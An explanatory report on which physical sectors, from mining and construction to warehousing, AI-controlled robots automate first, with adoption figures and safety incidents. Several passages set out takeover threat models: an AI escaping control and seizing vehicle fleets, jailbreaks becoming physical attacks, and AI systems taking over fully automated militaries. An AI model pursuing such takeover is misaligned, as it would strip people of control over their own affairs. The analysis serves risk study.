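# Which physical sectors AI automates first, and how the order affects the risks of takeover and misuse

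## What it means to automate a physical sector

Physical sectors are the parts of an economy or a state that make, move or destroy material things, such as mining, construction, warehousing, road freight, manufacturing and the armed forces. Machines have been taking over work in these sectors for centuries, but a person usually still had to operate the machine or write out its movements in advance. That is changing through embodiment, which means connecting an AI system to sensors and machinery so that its outputs move things in the physical world.

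Robots are spreading through these sectors at different speeds. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about the order because an AI that escaped human control, or a general attempting a coup, could do very different things with a fleet of armed vehicles than with a fleet of forklifts.

### Body, controller and general AI

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on them. Its body consists of a structure, a power source, sensors and actuators (the motors and grippers that produce movement). Its controller turns sensor readings into movements. Robots do not need AI, and the review lists early robotic vacuum cleaners and remotely operated surgical instruments among those that have none.

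Controllers vary a great deal. A factory arm follows a "task program", which Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025*, a handbook on the industry's main statistics, as a set of instructions for the motions of one job. To give the arm another job, someone has to change the program. A driverless truck needs a more elaborate controller to recognise obstacles and steer around them, but the software is still narrow and only drives the truck where a dispatcher sends it.

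A general AI, the kind of model that also writes code and answers questions, can sit above the controller and work out what the machine should do next. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars shows these layers. The body is a vehicle the size of a car, and the controller is onboard software that picks a path over the ground during a drive. For decades people did the job of the layer above, studying the terrain and plotting waypoints usually no more than about 100 metres apart, according to Space.com's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. In December 2025 NASA gave that job to Anthropic's Claude models for two drives. The rover covered 246 metres on the second, which NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs. Claude set the waypoints but not the aims of the mission. The rover had landed in 2021, before any Claude model existed, which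 shows that a general AI can be added to machines already in the field, years after the body and the controller.

Newer systems partly merge the layers. A robot foundation model is a large AI model trained on images, language and robot movements, meant to control many kinds of robot. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which control a robot much as a chatbot produces text. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as next-token prediction, in which the model uses camera images and a written instruction to predict the next small piece of output, and the robot moves accordingly. Google DeepMind advertises its family of such models, *Gemini Robotics*, as "The intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The company introduced its newest vision-language-action model in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). A related model works at a higher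 level, calling on software tools and coordinating several robots (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Hands remain a weak point. When one model gained control of a humanoid's whole body in July, dexterity still lagged (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*).

A robot run by a general model poses different risks from a driverless truck run by narrow software, mostly because the robot will do a wider range of things on command. A criminal or hostile AI that broke into a truck fleet's dispatch system could crash trucks, block roads and stop production, but couldn't get the truck software to do a new kind of task. That software has no plans of its own, so the trucks matter for an AI takeover only as equipment that a more capable system might seize. A machine run by a general model may need only a new instruction to do a new task,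 though its body still limits what it can do.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "embodiment gain" for the capability a model adds when it can act physically as well as supply information. The model's known weaknesses then have physical consequences. A hallucination (a confident false output) may become a wrong movement, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) may become an attack. The paper also discusses monoculture, where one or a few models dominate and a subtle flaw in one turns up everywhere. That concern applies with some force to a model intended for every kind of robot, whereas a fault in one mine's truck software affects only the trucks that run it.

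### Levels of autonomy

A machine with no one on board may still be remotely operated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance and the machine makes few or no decisions. With a surgical robot, for example, the surgeon moves the controls and the instruments follow.

In supervised autonomy, the machine does the task itself while a person, often watching several machines at once, can step in. For example, an operator in a control room might monitor a dozen driverless trucks and take over when one stops in front of a fallen rock.

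Full autonomy means the machine completes its task, including handling surprises, without a person watching or stepping in. The Mars rover Perseverance comes close to this during a drive. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve minutes each way, and anyone on Earth would see a problem too late to step in.

These levels describe a machine at a particular task, and the same machine can move between them. The rover drives alone, but people review the results and plan what it does next. Military machines can also change levels because of radio jamming, which on battlefields such as Ukraine's can cut operators off from their drones and ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles). Stanford's reviewers describe two responses, more onboard autonomy or a fibre-optic cable that the machine unspools behind it. An army may therefore end up with more autonomy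 than it first wanted, because a machine that relies on a radio link can stop working when the link is jammed.

Robots classed as autonomous can also depend on human operators. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts a robot as a humanoid only if it operates autonomously, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). But the federation acknowledges in a press release, which LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a human teleoperator.

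### How to measure adoption

Units shipped are the easiest thing to count, but probably the poorest guide to how much work robots do. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that many of them did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were running pilots with single-digit or low double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. The count also excludes military and consumer humanoids, so it can't be used to compare military use with industrial use. Totals for other service robots come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing different editions of its report.

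The number of working units would be a better measure if anyone could observe it. For factory robots, the federation publishes an estimate called the "operational stock". Müller explains that in most countries nobody counts the machines, so the statisticians add up the last twelve years of installations and assume that every robot leaves service after exactly twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the true average might be nearer fifteen years, while cheap recent models may last less than five. Some suppliers report shipments instead of installations, so the total can include robots still in a warehouse.

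The definition of a robot matters even more when comparing sectors, because a warehouse could run almost without people and add almost nothing to the factory figure. That figure covers programmable arms and similar manipulators, but leaves out remotely operated manipulators and automated storage and retrieval systems. The federation classes wheeled mobile robots as service robots. If a company bolts an arm to a mobile platform, the arm is counted in the industrial statistics and the platform in the service statistics.

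With those cautions, the number of robots in factories is the best available baseline. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that this number reached a record 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots during the year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. Its November 2026 figures put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the most, with 1,066 per 10,000.

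A third measure is the share of tasks that machines do. It comes closer to what most people mean by automation, but the share depends on whether one counts tasks by number, hours or wages. It also hides bottlenecks. If machines dig, load and haul all the ore in a mine but only people can replace a torn conveyor belt, the share of automated tasks may be 95%, yet when a belt tears, the mine still stops until people replace it.

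Measuring how much output would be lost if people left addresses that problem directly, because the loss would reflect every indispensable task they do. But nobody runs this experiment, and the result would depend on how long people stayed away and who counted as "people". A plant that can run unattended through a night shift may not be able to run for a month, and it may matter whether the local repair firm and the power station's staff left too.

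### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses this last measure to define three thresholds in an essay for Planned Obsolescence. *H* is the share of a sector's output that would be lost if all the people left, and *M* is the share that would be lost if all the machines were removed.

- Adequacy is the point at which *H* first falls below 100%. The machines alone produce something, however slowly and badly.
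- Parity is the point at which *M* exceeds *H*. Losing the machines would now hurt more than losing the people, although people may still be better at many important subtasks.
- Supremacy is the point at which *H* turns negative, so that output would rise if the people left.

Farming shows why *H* and *M* need not add up to 100%. Cotra estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery. They would fall by 100% without people, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. People and machines each multiply what the other can do, so a sector can depend almost totally on both. Heavy mechanisation is therefore not evidence that a sector has reached adequacy, and Cotra holds that no major sector ever has. Chess is the standard example of supremacy. A person working with a strong chess program can still draw against another program, but only by deferring to the machine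 on every move.

Cotra frames parity in terms of removing AIs. If that includes removing ordinary machinery, a physical sector may reach parity very soon after adequacy. For example, a farm that would lose 95% of its harvest without machines passes parity as soon as the machines alone can bring in more than 5%, but it would still need farmers. Parity in a mechanised sector is therefore weaker evidence that humans are dispensable than the name suggests.

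The thresholds are also hard to see from outside. Cotra points out that nobody would hand a sector over to machines that were only just adequate, so adequacy could pass unnoticed. She expects AI research to cross all three thresholds first. AI production would follow, including chip factories, power plants and the mining behind them, as robots spread and learn the necessary skills. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. This would come well before supremacy in AI production. Cotra argues that by the time of supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried.

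### Takeover, misuse and the two paths

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI or robots by people to do serious harm. The difference is whose aims the machines serve. If a robot army occupies a capital on the orders of a few officers, that is misuse, specifically an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. If the same army acted for the AI that runs it, that would be a takeover, though the two might look the same to a bystander. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists AI takeover and power-concentrating mechanisms as separate challenges. Accidents are neither takeover nor misuse. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted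 table, where no one intends harm.

On the military-first path, armed forces field large numbers of AI-controlled robots before civilian industry does. On the civilian-first path, the order is reversed. Both definitions count only robots controlled by AI. Five million factory robots do not put the world on the civilian-first path, because an arm that repeats a task program is not controlled by AI. A large fleet of remotely operated military vehicles does not put it on the military-first path either.

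Both paths are idealised, and they can overlap. One country may follow the first while its neighbour follows the second. Much military work is ordinary haulage under worse conditions. Stanford's reviewers describe ground robots that carry water, ammunition and medical supplies, and note that the Pentagon is turning to Silicon Valley start-ups for cheap hardware and smarter systems. A robot foundation model that controls many kinds of robot body can serve a warehouse and a supply battalion in the same year. Perlo and colleagues, who write mainly about civilian robots, warn that the spread of even these robots could concentrate corporate power quickly enough to help bring about a coup.

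## Mines and building sites

Mines and building sites both use trucks, excavators, dozers and drills to move earth and rock. Mining companies, whose metals and coal are also used in AI production, have run driverless trucks commercially since 2008, and thousands now operate worldwide. On most building sites, a person still sits in every cab. Because the machines are so similar, most of the difference in automation probably comes from the sites themselves and how companies organise the work.

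### How autonomous haulage works

In autonomous haulage, driverless trucks carry ore and waste rock around a mine. The work is very repetitive. An excavator loads the truck, which drives to a crusher or waste dump, tips out the load and returns, day and night, often for years.

Driverless trucks need a digital map of the mine's roads, intersections, loading areas and dumps, which staff update as digging reshapes the pit. Differences between the map and the ground can be dangerous. At a mine in Western Australia in 2014, the control room directed a truck to turn right at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The driver of a water cart, a tanker that sprays the roads, was coming the other way and didn't know the truck would turn. The two vehicles collided, and the driver suffered minor injuries, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident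 Report No. 226*.

Each truck locates itself mainly by satellite signals and steers to stay in its lane on the map. At the Hainan Leiming mine in China, disturbances in the upper atmosphere degrade these signals for several hours every day, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) from EACON, a large Chinese supplier of driverless truck systems. EACON adapted its trucks to work there despite these disturbances.

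Central software decides where each truck goes next and clears it to drive along a stretch of road. People driving nearby can see this stretch on a screen as a "permission line". Each of their vehicles broadcasts its position with a safety boundary around it, and a truck brakes if a boundary crosses its path.

The truck also carries sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles that don't broadcast a signal, such as a fallen rock. These sensors are worse at detecting whether the road is slippery. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 incidents with driverless trucks that Western Australia's regulator summarised between 2010 and 2021. In ten of them, the truck lost its grip on a wet road, sometimes because a water cart had just soaked the road. Control room staff can't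 see the state of the road either, so they rely on people in the pit to report it and then slow the trucks down.

Because obstacle detection sometimes fails, mines try to keep people out of the trucks' way. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice, recommends controlled entry points, signs and perimeter protection around the area where the trucks work. It also recommends considering separate roads for light vehicles. Water carts, graders and repair crews still have to enter the area, and their drivers need training and a screen that shows the trucks. Crews can also lock part of the map so that no truck enters while they are there, but trucks have driven into areas that crews forgot to lock.

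A truck stops when it meets something it can't handle or loses its communications link. Under the code, systems should shut down to a safe condition if part of them fails. If the truck can't continue by itself, the control room sends someone to drive it away manually, and other trucks may have to pass it in a single lane.

Autonomous trucks can be more dangerous when they restart than when they stop. In December 2019, two trucks at a mine stopped, as intended, when a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two workers to move them. Other people in the area then switched off the equipment in their light vehicles, which removed the safety boundaries that had been holding the trucks in place. Both trucks drove forward as the workers were boarding. One worker braked from the cab and the other stepped out of the way, so WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* treats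 it as a near miss. Australia's Mining Monthly reported another case, in which a truck reversed into an excavator after communications came back.

These trucks therefore work under supervised autonomy, and their supervisors don't have to be close by. The control room for Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, is about 1,100 kilometres away in Perth, according to Epiroc (2025), the Swedish equipment maker that supplies the system.

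### From a few mines to thousands of trucks

Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, put the first commercial fleet of driverless trucks to work in 2008 at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile. Rio Tinto introduced them at its iron ore mines in Western Australia soon afterwards. Growth was slow for the next decade. Robarts (2025), in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, blames high capital costs, poor connectivity, difficulty fitting the new systems to old ones, and doubts about the return, especially at smaller mines. The share of the world's main mining machines that were autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated rose from less than 1% in 2020 to 4.2% in November 2025.

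Australia had the most driverless haul trucks until recently, with 975 of the nearly 1,600 at the world's surface mines in May 2023 (S&P Global, 2023). China overtook it within about two years. China's fleet grew from 562 in July 2024 to 2,090 in July 2025, while Australia's grew from 927 to 1,024, according to Mining Technology. An earlier industry forecast, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, was that the worldwide total would pass 1,800 by the end of 2025.

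Government pressure is one reason for China's growth. EACON's results describe revised coal mine safety regulations, in force since February 2026, that encourage mines to install automated equipment. Guidance from June requires mines with serious hazards or a record of major accidents to adopt what officials call intelligent systems. Scale probably helps too, because a large fleet spreads the cost of the control system over more trucks. EACON's largest fleet at a single mine has 566 trucks, and nine of its sites have more than 100 each. The company still loses money, as its gross profit in the first half of 2026 didn't cover its research and development spending.

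The difference between shipments and working machines matters for trucks too. CiDi, another Chinese supplier, has shipped more than 1,900 trucks in total, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Three weeks earlier, TechNode's *CiDi targets overseas growth for autonomous mining equipment* (2026) put CiDi's fleet at more than 1,700 vehicles across 30 mines and quarries. Some of the shipped trucks may be in transit, waiting for tests or retired. CiDi said that the more than 1,500 trucks it reported at the end of February included some it was still delivering.

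At the end of June 2026, EACON had over 3,100 active trucks, nearly double the number a year earlier, and over 1,000 more on order or on their way. By September it had installed its system on more than 3,500 trucks, more than 1,500 of them battery-electric, according to the trade magazine Skillings. This is the number of installations, so it may include some trucks that no longer run.

The best world total comes from the market research company GlobalData. Its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. Although the count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, the figure for China looks too low. EACON's active trucks and CiDi's fleet add up to about 4,800, nearly all in China, and other companies supply trucks there too. EACON estimates that about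 6,000 were active in the country at the end of June. Adding that estimate to GlobalData's count for the rest of the world gives about 7,800 worldwide. The true number is probably between the two totals.

The number of trucks is also a poor guide to how much rock they move. Roy Hill's 78 driverless trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes by November 2026, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). CiDi had about twenty times as many trucks, but they had moved only a little over 140 million tonnes by the end of February. CiDi's fleet is newer, with 630 trucks delivered in 2025 alone, and the trucks in most Chinese fleets are much smaller than those in Australian iron ore mines. Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) reports 300 million tonnes from 1.2 million trips at Roy Hill, or about 250 tonnes a trip. Komatsu commissioned its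 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April 2026, and its system has moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes, as Pitts reported. All these totals include waste rock as well as ore, so they overstate how much the mines sold.

All 78 trucks at Roy Hill had drivers until Epiroc and the mine's owner, Hancock Iron Ore, converted them to run without drivers. Freeport-McMoRan has converted a fleet of 33 at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona. As with the Mars rover, automation can reach machines already in the field. In any sector with many machines that a computer can steer and brake, the number under AI control could therefore rise faster than factories build new ones.

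### Output, safety and jobs

Most figures on output come from the companies that run or sell the trucks. Miners typically cite productivity gains of 10% to 30%, according to Robarts. BHP reported a 20% saving in operating costs at its Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*.

CiDi makes the more modest claim that its trucks are 104% as efficient as human drivers, a figure that China's national metrology institute certified in 2022, according to Mining Digital's *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining*. The larger gains may come mostly from longer hours rather than better driving. A mining company quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explained that a drill operator on site takes an hour for lunch and may spend another hour travelling to the canteen and back, while an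 autonomous drill keeps working through lunch and shift changes.

The safety evidence is better, although it also starts with company figures. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports that BHP found 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. But mines differ in their roads, traffic and weather, which may explain some of the gap.

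Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) avoid this problem in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* by analysing 998 safety-related incidents at a single mine in Western Australia. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, only about a tenth fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. Yet Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate over the four years in which it introduced driverless trucks.

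The 90% figure compares the whole mine at the end of the period with the whole mine at the start, and other practices may also have changed in that time. The hourly rates compare the two kinds of truck, averaged over several years, and would include any early problems with the new system. The hourly comparison is the fairer test of the trucks themselves, and its result is much less favourable to driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues concluded that driverless trucks had changed the mine's risks, and rejected the popular idea that automation eliminates them. The most frequent hazard changed from a lack of awareness, when the trucks had drivers, to the condition of the road.

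Driverless trucks could have about as many incidents per hour as other trucks and still injure far fewer people, because nobody is in the cab. In one incident that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, a driverless truck slid on a wet ramp and rolled onto its cab side, which could have killed a driver if one had been inside.

Most of the remaining danger comes from having people and the trucks in the same place. In 18 of the 53 incidents, someone drove a vehicle into a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Some drivers misread the screen, and one was looking at it instead of the road. Another drove straight through an intersection less than ten metres from a truck that had braked, and that might not have stopped if the road had been wet. The reviewers think this driver may have trusted the technology too much.

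There is much less evidence on jobs. One controller at a Western Australian mine described looking after about 25 trucks on average, together with a "builder" who plans the trucks' work. If the mine runs day and night with four crews, those trucks would need about 100 drivers, or eight controllers and builders once automated. The automated mine would also need more technicians, trainers and network engineers, so the net loss would be less than about 92 jobs. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mines redefining roles and retraining workers. Some drivers have presumably moved into the new jobs, but we can't tell from the retraining whether total employment rose or fell.

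The new jobs can also be hard. Several controllers expected automation to make their work easier but found it harder, according to research that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite. Some went up to six hours without even a toilet break because no one could take over. Mines have struggled to find and keep controllers. The shortage adds to the workload of those who stay, and more of them burn out. For now, then, the supply of trained people limits how quickly driverless fleets can grow.

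### The work around the trucks

Driving a truck along a known road is one of the easier jobs in a mine. Loading it is harder, because the excavator must dig into a pile that changes shape with every scoop. When Australia's Mining Monthly reported the collision with the excavator, no manufacturer had automated loading. CiDi now has partially automated excavators in Australia and plans a larger rollout there this year. It also plans robots for drilling and blasting, according to Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026).

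Dozers are partly automated. In one Australian system, an operator in a control room supervises up to four of them. The operator assigns a dozer a strip of ground and makes the first push remotely. The dozer then repeats the push by itself until it finishes the job or has made twelve passes, after which the operator has to reconnect. The mine kept its dozers busy for 25% more of the time, but the operators needed a lot of training and began with two machines each. In 2019 one of these dozers collided with an excavator working at the back of its strip. The mine had a rule to keep manned machines out of active strips, but nothing physically prevented the excavator from entering.

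A mine with driverless trucks still needs people for much of its other work, including most loading, handling explosives, maintaining roads, making repairs and recovering stopped trucks. Without them, each truck would eventually be blocked by a rock or lose its network connection and stop, so the mine does not meet Cotra's adequacy threshold.

### Why building sites are further behind

Quarries, which dig the stone and sand for concrete and roads, are starting to buy the mining industry's systems. Heidelberg Materials, one of the world's largest makers of building materials, agreed in 2025 to put driverless systems on more than 100 trucks over three years, according to Mining Technology. Epiroc (2026) has won an order to bring the Roy Hill system to the sector, and has supplied Luck Stone, an American producer, with what it describes as the quarry market's first fully autonomous surface drill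 rig. A quarry belongs to the construction business but works like a small mine, because it has one operator, stays in the same place for decades and moves the same material along the same roads.

On building sites themselves, the robots in paid use mostly do one narrow task:

- For surveying, drones photograph the ground and software turns the pictures into a model of how much earth the contractor has moved.
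- For layout marking, small wheeled printers from companies such as Dusty Robotics and HP draw the positions of walls and pipes on a bare concrete floor, which saves workers from measuring each line by hand.
- For drilling, the toolmaker Hilti sells a robot called Jaibot that drills holes in ceilings at points from a digital plan of the building. A worker moves it from one spot to the next.
- For earthmoving, dozers can adjust their own blades to match a digital design, but usually with an operator in the cab to drive.

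Counts of working machines are harder to find for construction than for mining. An analyst can check the world's large mines one by one, but a layout printer might work on five building sites in a month and sit unused between jobs.

Autonomous earthmoving has done best on building sites that resemble mines. Built Robotics, a Californian company, began with kits to automate excavators and later turned to machines that drive steel piles on solar farms. A solar farm is a big open field with few people in it, and it needs thousands of nearly identical piles. City plots are harder to automate because they are cramped, have pipes under the ground and pedestrians outside the fence, and involve less repetitive work.

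Bricklaying shows that a robot can work and still not sell. Construction Robotics, a company in New York State, launched a bricklaying machine called SAM100 in the mid-2010s. Its arm, mounted on a platform that moved along the wall, put mortar on each brick and set it in place. On a long straight wall it could lay bricks faster than a mason, but people still had to set it up, load it, tidy the joints and build the corners. Many walls have too many corners and windows for the faster laying to make up for the set-up time. SAM100 never became common, and the company put more of its effort into a simpler arm that holds heavy blocks while a mason guides them. Hadrian X, a robot made by the Australian company FBR, lays blocks from a long boom on a truck and uses adhesive instead of mortar. It has built some houses but was still close to the pilot stage in 2025.

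Building contractors can't simply copy what mines do. Western Australia's code of practice for mines expects designers to plan the roads, intersections and parking areas around the autonomous trucks, and a road in a mine may last for months or years. On a building site the ground changes almost daily, and a space that a robot crossed in the morning may have a stack of plasterboard in it by the afternoon. Someone would have to keep correcting the robot's map, or the robot would need to cope without a good one.

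The code is also written for sites where someone is in charge of everyone. A mining company can close a road, train every driver and put a screen in every vehicle. A building site may have dozens of subcontractors, many of whom stay for only a few weeks. If the earthmoving firm wants a closed area for its driverless excavator, the plumbers and electricians have to wait or work somewhere else. They bear part of the cost while the earthmoving firm keeps the savings, so they have little reason to agree unless the main contractor forces or pays them to.

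The length of the project also matters. Before driverless trucks start work, a mine has to survey the area, install a communications network, test the trucks and train its staff. Suppose this costs $2 million. Over ten years, that is $200,000 a year, which a mine could easily recover by running a large fleet day and night. A contractor who needs to dig foundations for three months would have to recover the whole sum in that time, then pay much of it again at the next site. Even mining companies, which had far more time to earn the money back, hesitated for years over capital costs and uncertain returns.

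These barriers are getting lower, mostly because of suppliers' work for mines. EACON's trucks can now run over ordinary public 4G networks, so a mine doesn't have to build its own 5G network. EACON has also cut the minimum road width its trucks need by more than 20%, and they regularly share roads with human drivers. At one of CiDi's mines, 56 driverless trucks work alongside about 500 manned ones, according to Mining Digital. A system that needs less preparation and can work near people would suit a building contractor much better than the early Australian systems did. It would probably spread first to large earthworks, such as those for motorways and data centres. Indoor work will likely take longer, because robots would also need to climb stairs, squeeze past workers and use their hands.

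## Warehouses, delivery and road freight

A warehouse is more like a mine than a building site, because one company controls who walks on the floor and moves similar loads over the same ground day and night. Once a parcel leaves, it travels on public roads, where the company can't close a lane or train the other drivers. People still do nearly all the work of moving parcels by road.

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and publishes a good deal about them. In its more automated warehouses, and on the roads beyond, machines and people divide the work roughly like this:

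| Step | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Putting stock on shelves | Stow a small share of items | Check new stock and stow most of it |
| Moving shelves | Do nearly all of it | Deal with breakdowns and fallen items |
| Picking items for an order | Pick some, mainly from high and low shelves | Pick most |
| Packing | Make some packages to fit the order | Pack many orders |
| Sorting parcels | Do much of it | Handle what the machines can't |
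| Loading the lorry | Bring parcels to the dock | Move them onto the lorry |
| Driving between cities | Drive a few routes | Drive nearly all routes |
| Delivering to the door | Deliver in a few places | Deliver nearly everything |

### Moving the shelves

Amazon got its first large robot fleet by buying the robot maker Kiva in 2012. Kiva's low, flat machines drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker, so the worker doesn't have to walk the aisles. A later model, Hercules, can lift about 567 kilograms and is about 20 centimetres tall, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon says barcodes on the floor help the robots find their way.

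This design avoids the hardest problem in the warehouse, which is handling many different items. The robot carries a book and a bottle of shampoo in the same way because it only handles the shelf. Navigation is also easier because the floor is flat and the software that directs each robot tracks the positions of the others.

Companies are now adding more AI to the robots' controllers. Amazon says DeepFleet, a model that directs the robots' traffic, improves travel efficiency by 10%, according to GeekWire. In June the company unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

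### Why picking stayed hard

When the shelf arrives, someone has to take out the right item. A warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time, so a robot can't rely on knowing an item's shape or weight in advance. The items are jumbled in fabric bins, with elastic bands across the front to stop them falling out. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bands get in the way of the robot's cameras and gripper.

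Some of this difficulty comes from Amazon's choice to scatter products almost at random. This makes it less likely that several workstations will need the same shelf at once, which helps the warehouse as a whole but makes the work harder for a robot arm. People cope with the clutter easily, so Amazon had little reason to reduce it before introducing the arms.

In 2016 Amazon held a contest for robots that could handle its products. The winner handled about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). The contest used only tens of different products.

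Amazon's newest system, Vulcan, has separate machines for putting items on shelves and taking them off. Earlier arms relied on cameras and suction cups, but Vulcan also has a sense of touch, according to Amazon. The stowing machine photographs the shelf and estimates how much room it could make in each bin. Software then matches a bin to one of up to 32 items waiting nearby. One arm pulls the elastic bands aside while another pushes the contents over with a thin metal plank, and small conveyor belts inside the gripper feed the new item into the gap. If the plank meets too much resistance, the machine keeps the item and tries again elsewhere.

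Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts by a machine to put items away in a working warehouse. About 86% succeeded and 9% failed harmlessly. In most of the remaining 5%, something fell on the floor. The machine succeeded 91% of the time when it could put an item straight into free space or on top of a stack, but only 67% of the time when it had to push other items aside first.

In March 2025 these machines each stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person on the same floor. This comparison leaves out the work people do to support the machines. A person checks each item for damage and loads it into the system, feeding three machines at a time. At the error rate in the 100,000 attempts, each machine would also drop, damage or badly place an item about every five minutes, and someone has to deal with many of those mistakes. The saving in labour is still large if one person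 can feed three machines that together stow 672 items an hour.

Picking has gone less well. Huxiu, drawing on an Amazon paper, reports on 6,561 requests from early 2025 that software had already judged suitable for Vulcan. Vulcan tried to extract 5,157 of the items and got 4,690, which is 91% of its attempts but only 71% of all the requests. The second rate is lower because Vulcan often couldn't identify the item, move the bands or find a safe grip.

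The lower rate is more useful because a failure creates extra work. The order still has to go out, so another robot carries the whole shelf to a human workstation, which can add to congestion on the floor. Amazon therefore wants better software to decide which requests to send to Vulcan. These figures come from an early deployment and Vulcan has probably improved since, but Amazon doesn't expect to use it more widely until 2027.

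For now, Amazon gives Vulcan mainly the highest and lowest bins, which people have to climb a ladder or crouch to reach. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if machines stowed only the top rows, the human stowers would work 4.5% faster. So a robot can be worth having even if it is slower than a person and can't do the whole job.

In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms at one station. By February 2026, it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

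### From the box to the dock

Automation gets easier again once the item is in a package, because a parcel is usually a box or an envelope and the order in which the robot picks parcels up matters little. Amazon's Robin arm lifts parcels off a conveyor belt with suction cups and puts them on mobile robots. By 2023, the Robin fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023).

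Robin also shows why a large fleet helps with training. Engineers first wrote rules for choosing a parcel, such as taking the biggest or the highest. They then trained a model on records of real picks to predict which grip would work. In a test with more than a million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.7% of the time and the best set of rules 92.3%. At 6 million picks a day, that difference would prevent about 87,000 failures each day.

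Another arm, Cardinal, stacks parcels into carts. At a warehouse in Tennessee, mobile robots bring the orders to the exit dock, where people move them onto a lorry (Fortune, 2024). To load a lorry by hand, workers have to build a stable wall out of boxes of different sizes, some of them heavy, in a space that changes as it fills. Several companies sell robots that load or unload trailers, and some hope to use humanoids for this work, but neither type of robot has replaced the dock crew.

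### Robots and jobs

Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that most of the company's robots move things around. Only a few thousand are arms that handle products or parcels, though Amazon expects to more than double that number this year. The company employs more than 1.5 million people. A robot that carries shelves replaces only the walking in a worker's job, so comparing the number of robots with the number of employees is a poor measure of how much work has been automated.

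Other companies are buying similar machines. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than in 2024 and nearly half of all professional service robots sold, according to an International Federation of Robotics release carried by PR Leap. These figures come from a survey of suppliers, which may miss the robots Amazon makes for itself. Many customers now rent robots, which spares small warehouses the kind of upfront cost that held back automation in mines.

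When Amazon discusses staffing, it emphasizes the new jobs. Its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. These roles are a minority of warehouse jobs, so total employment there could still be lower.

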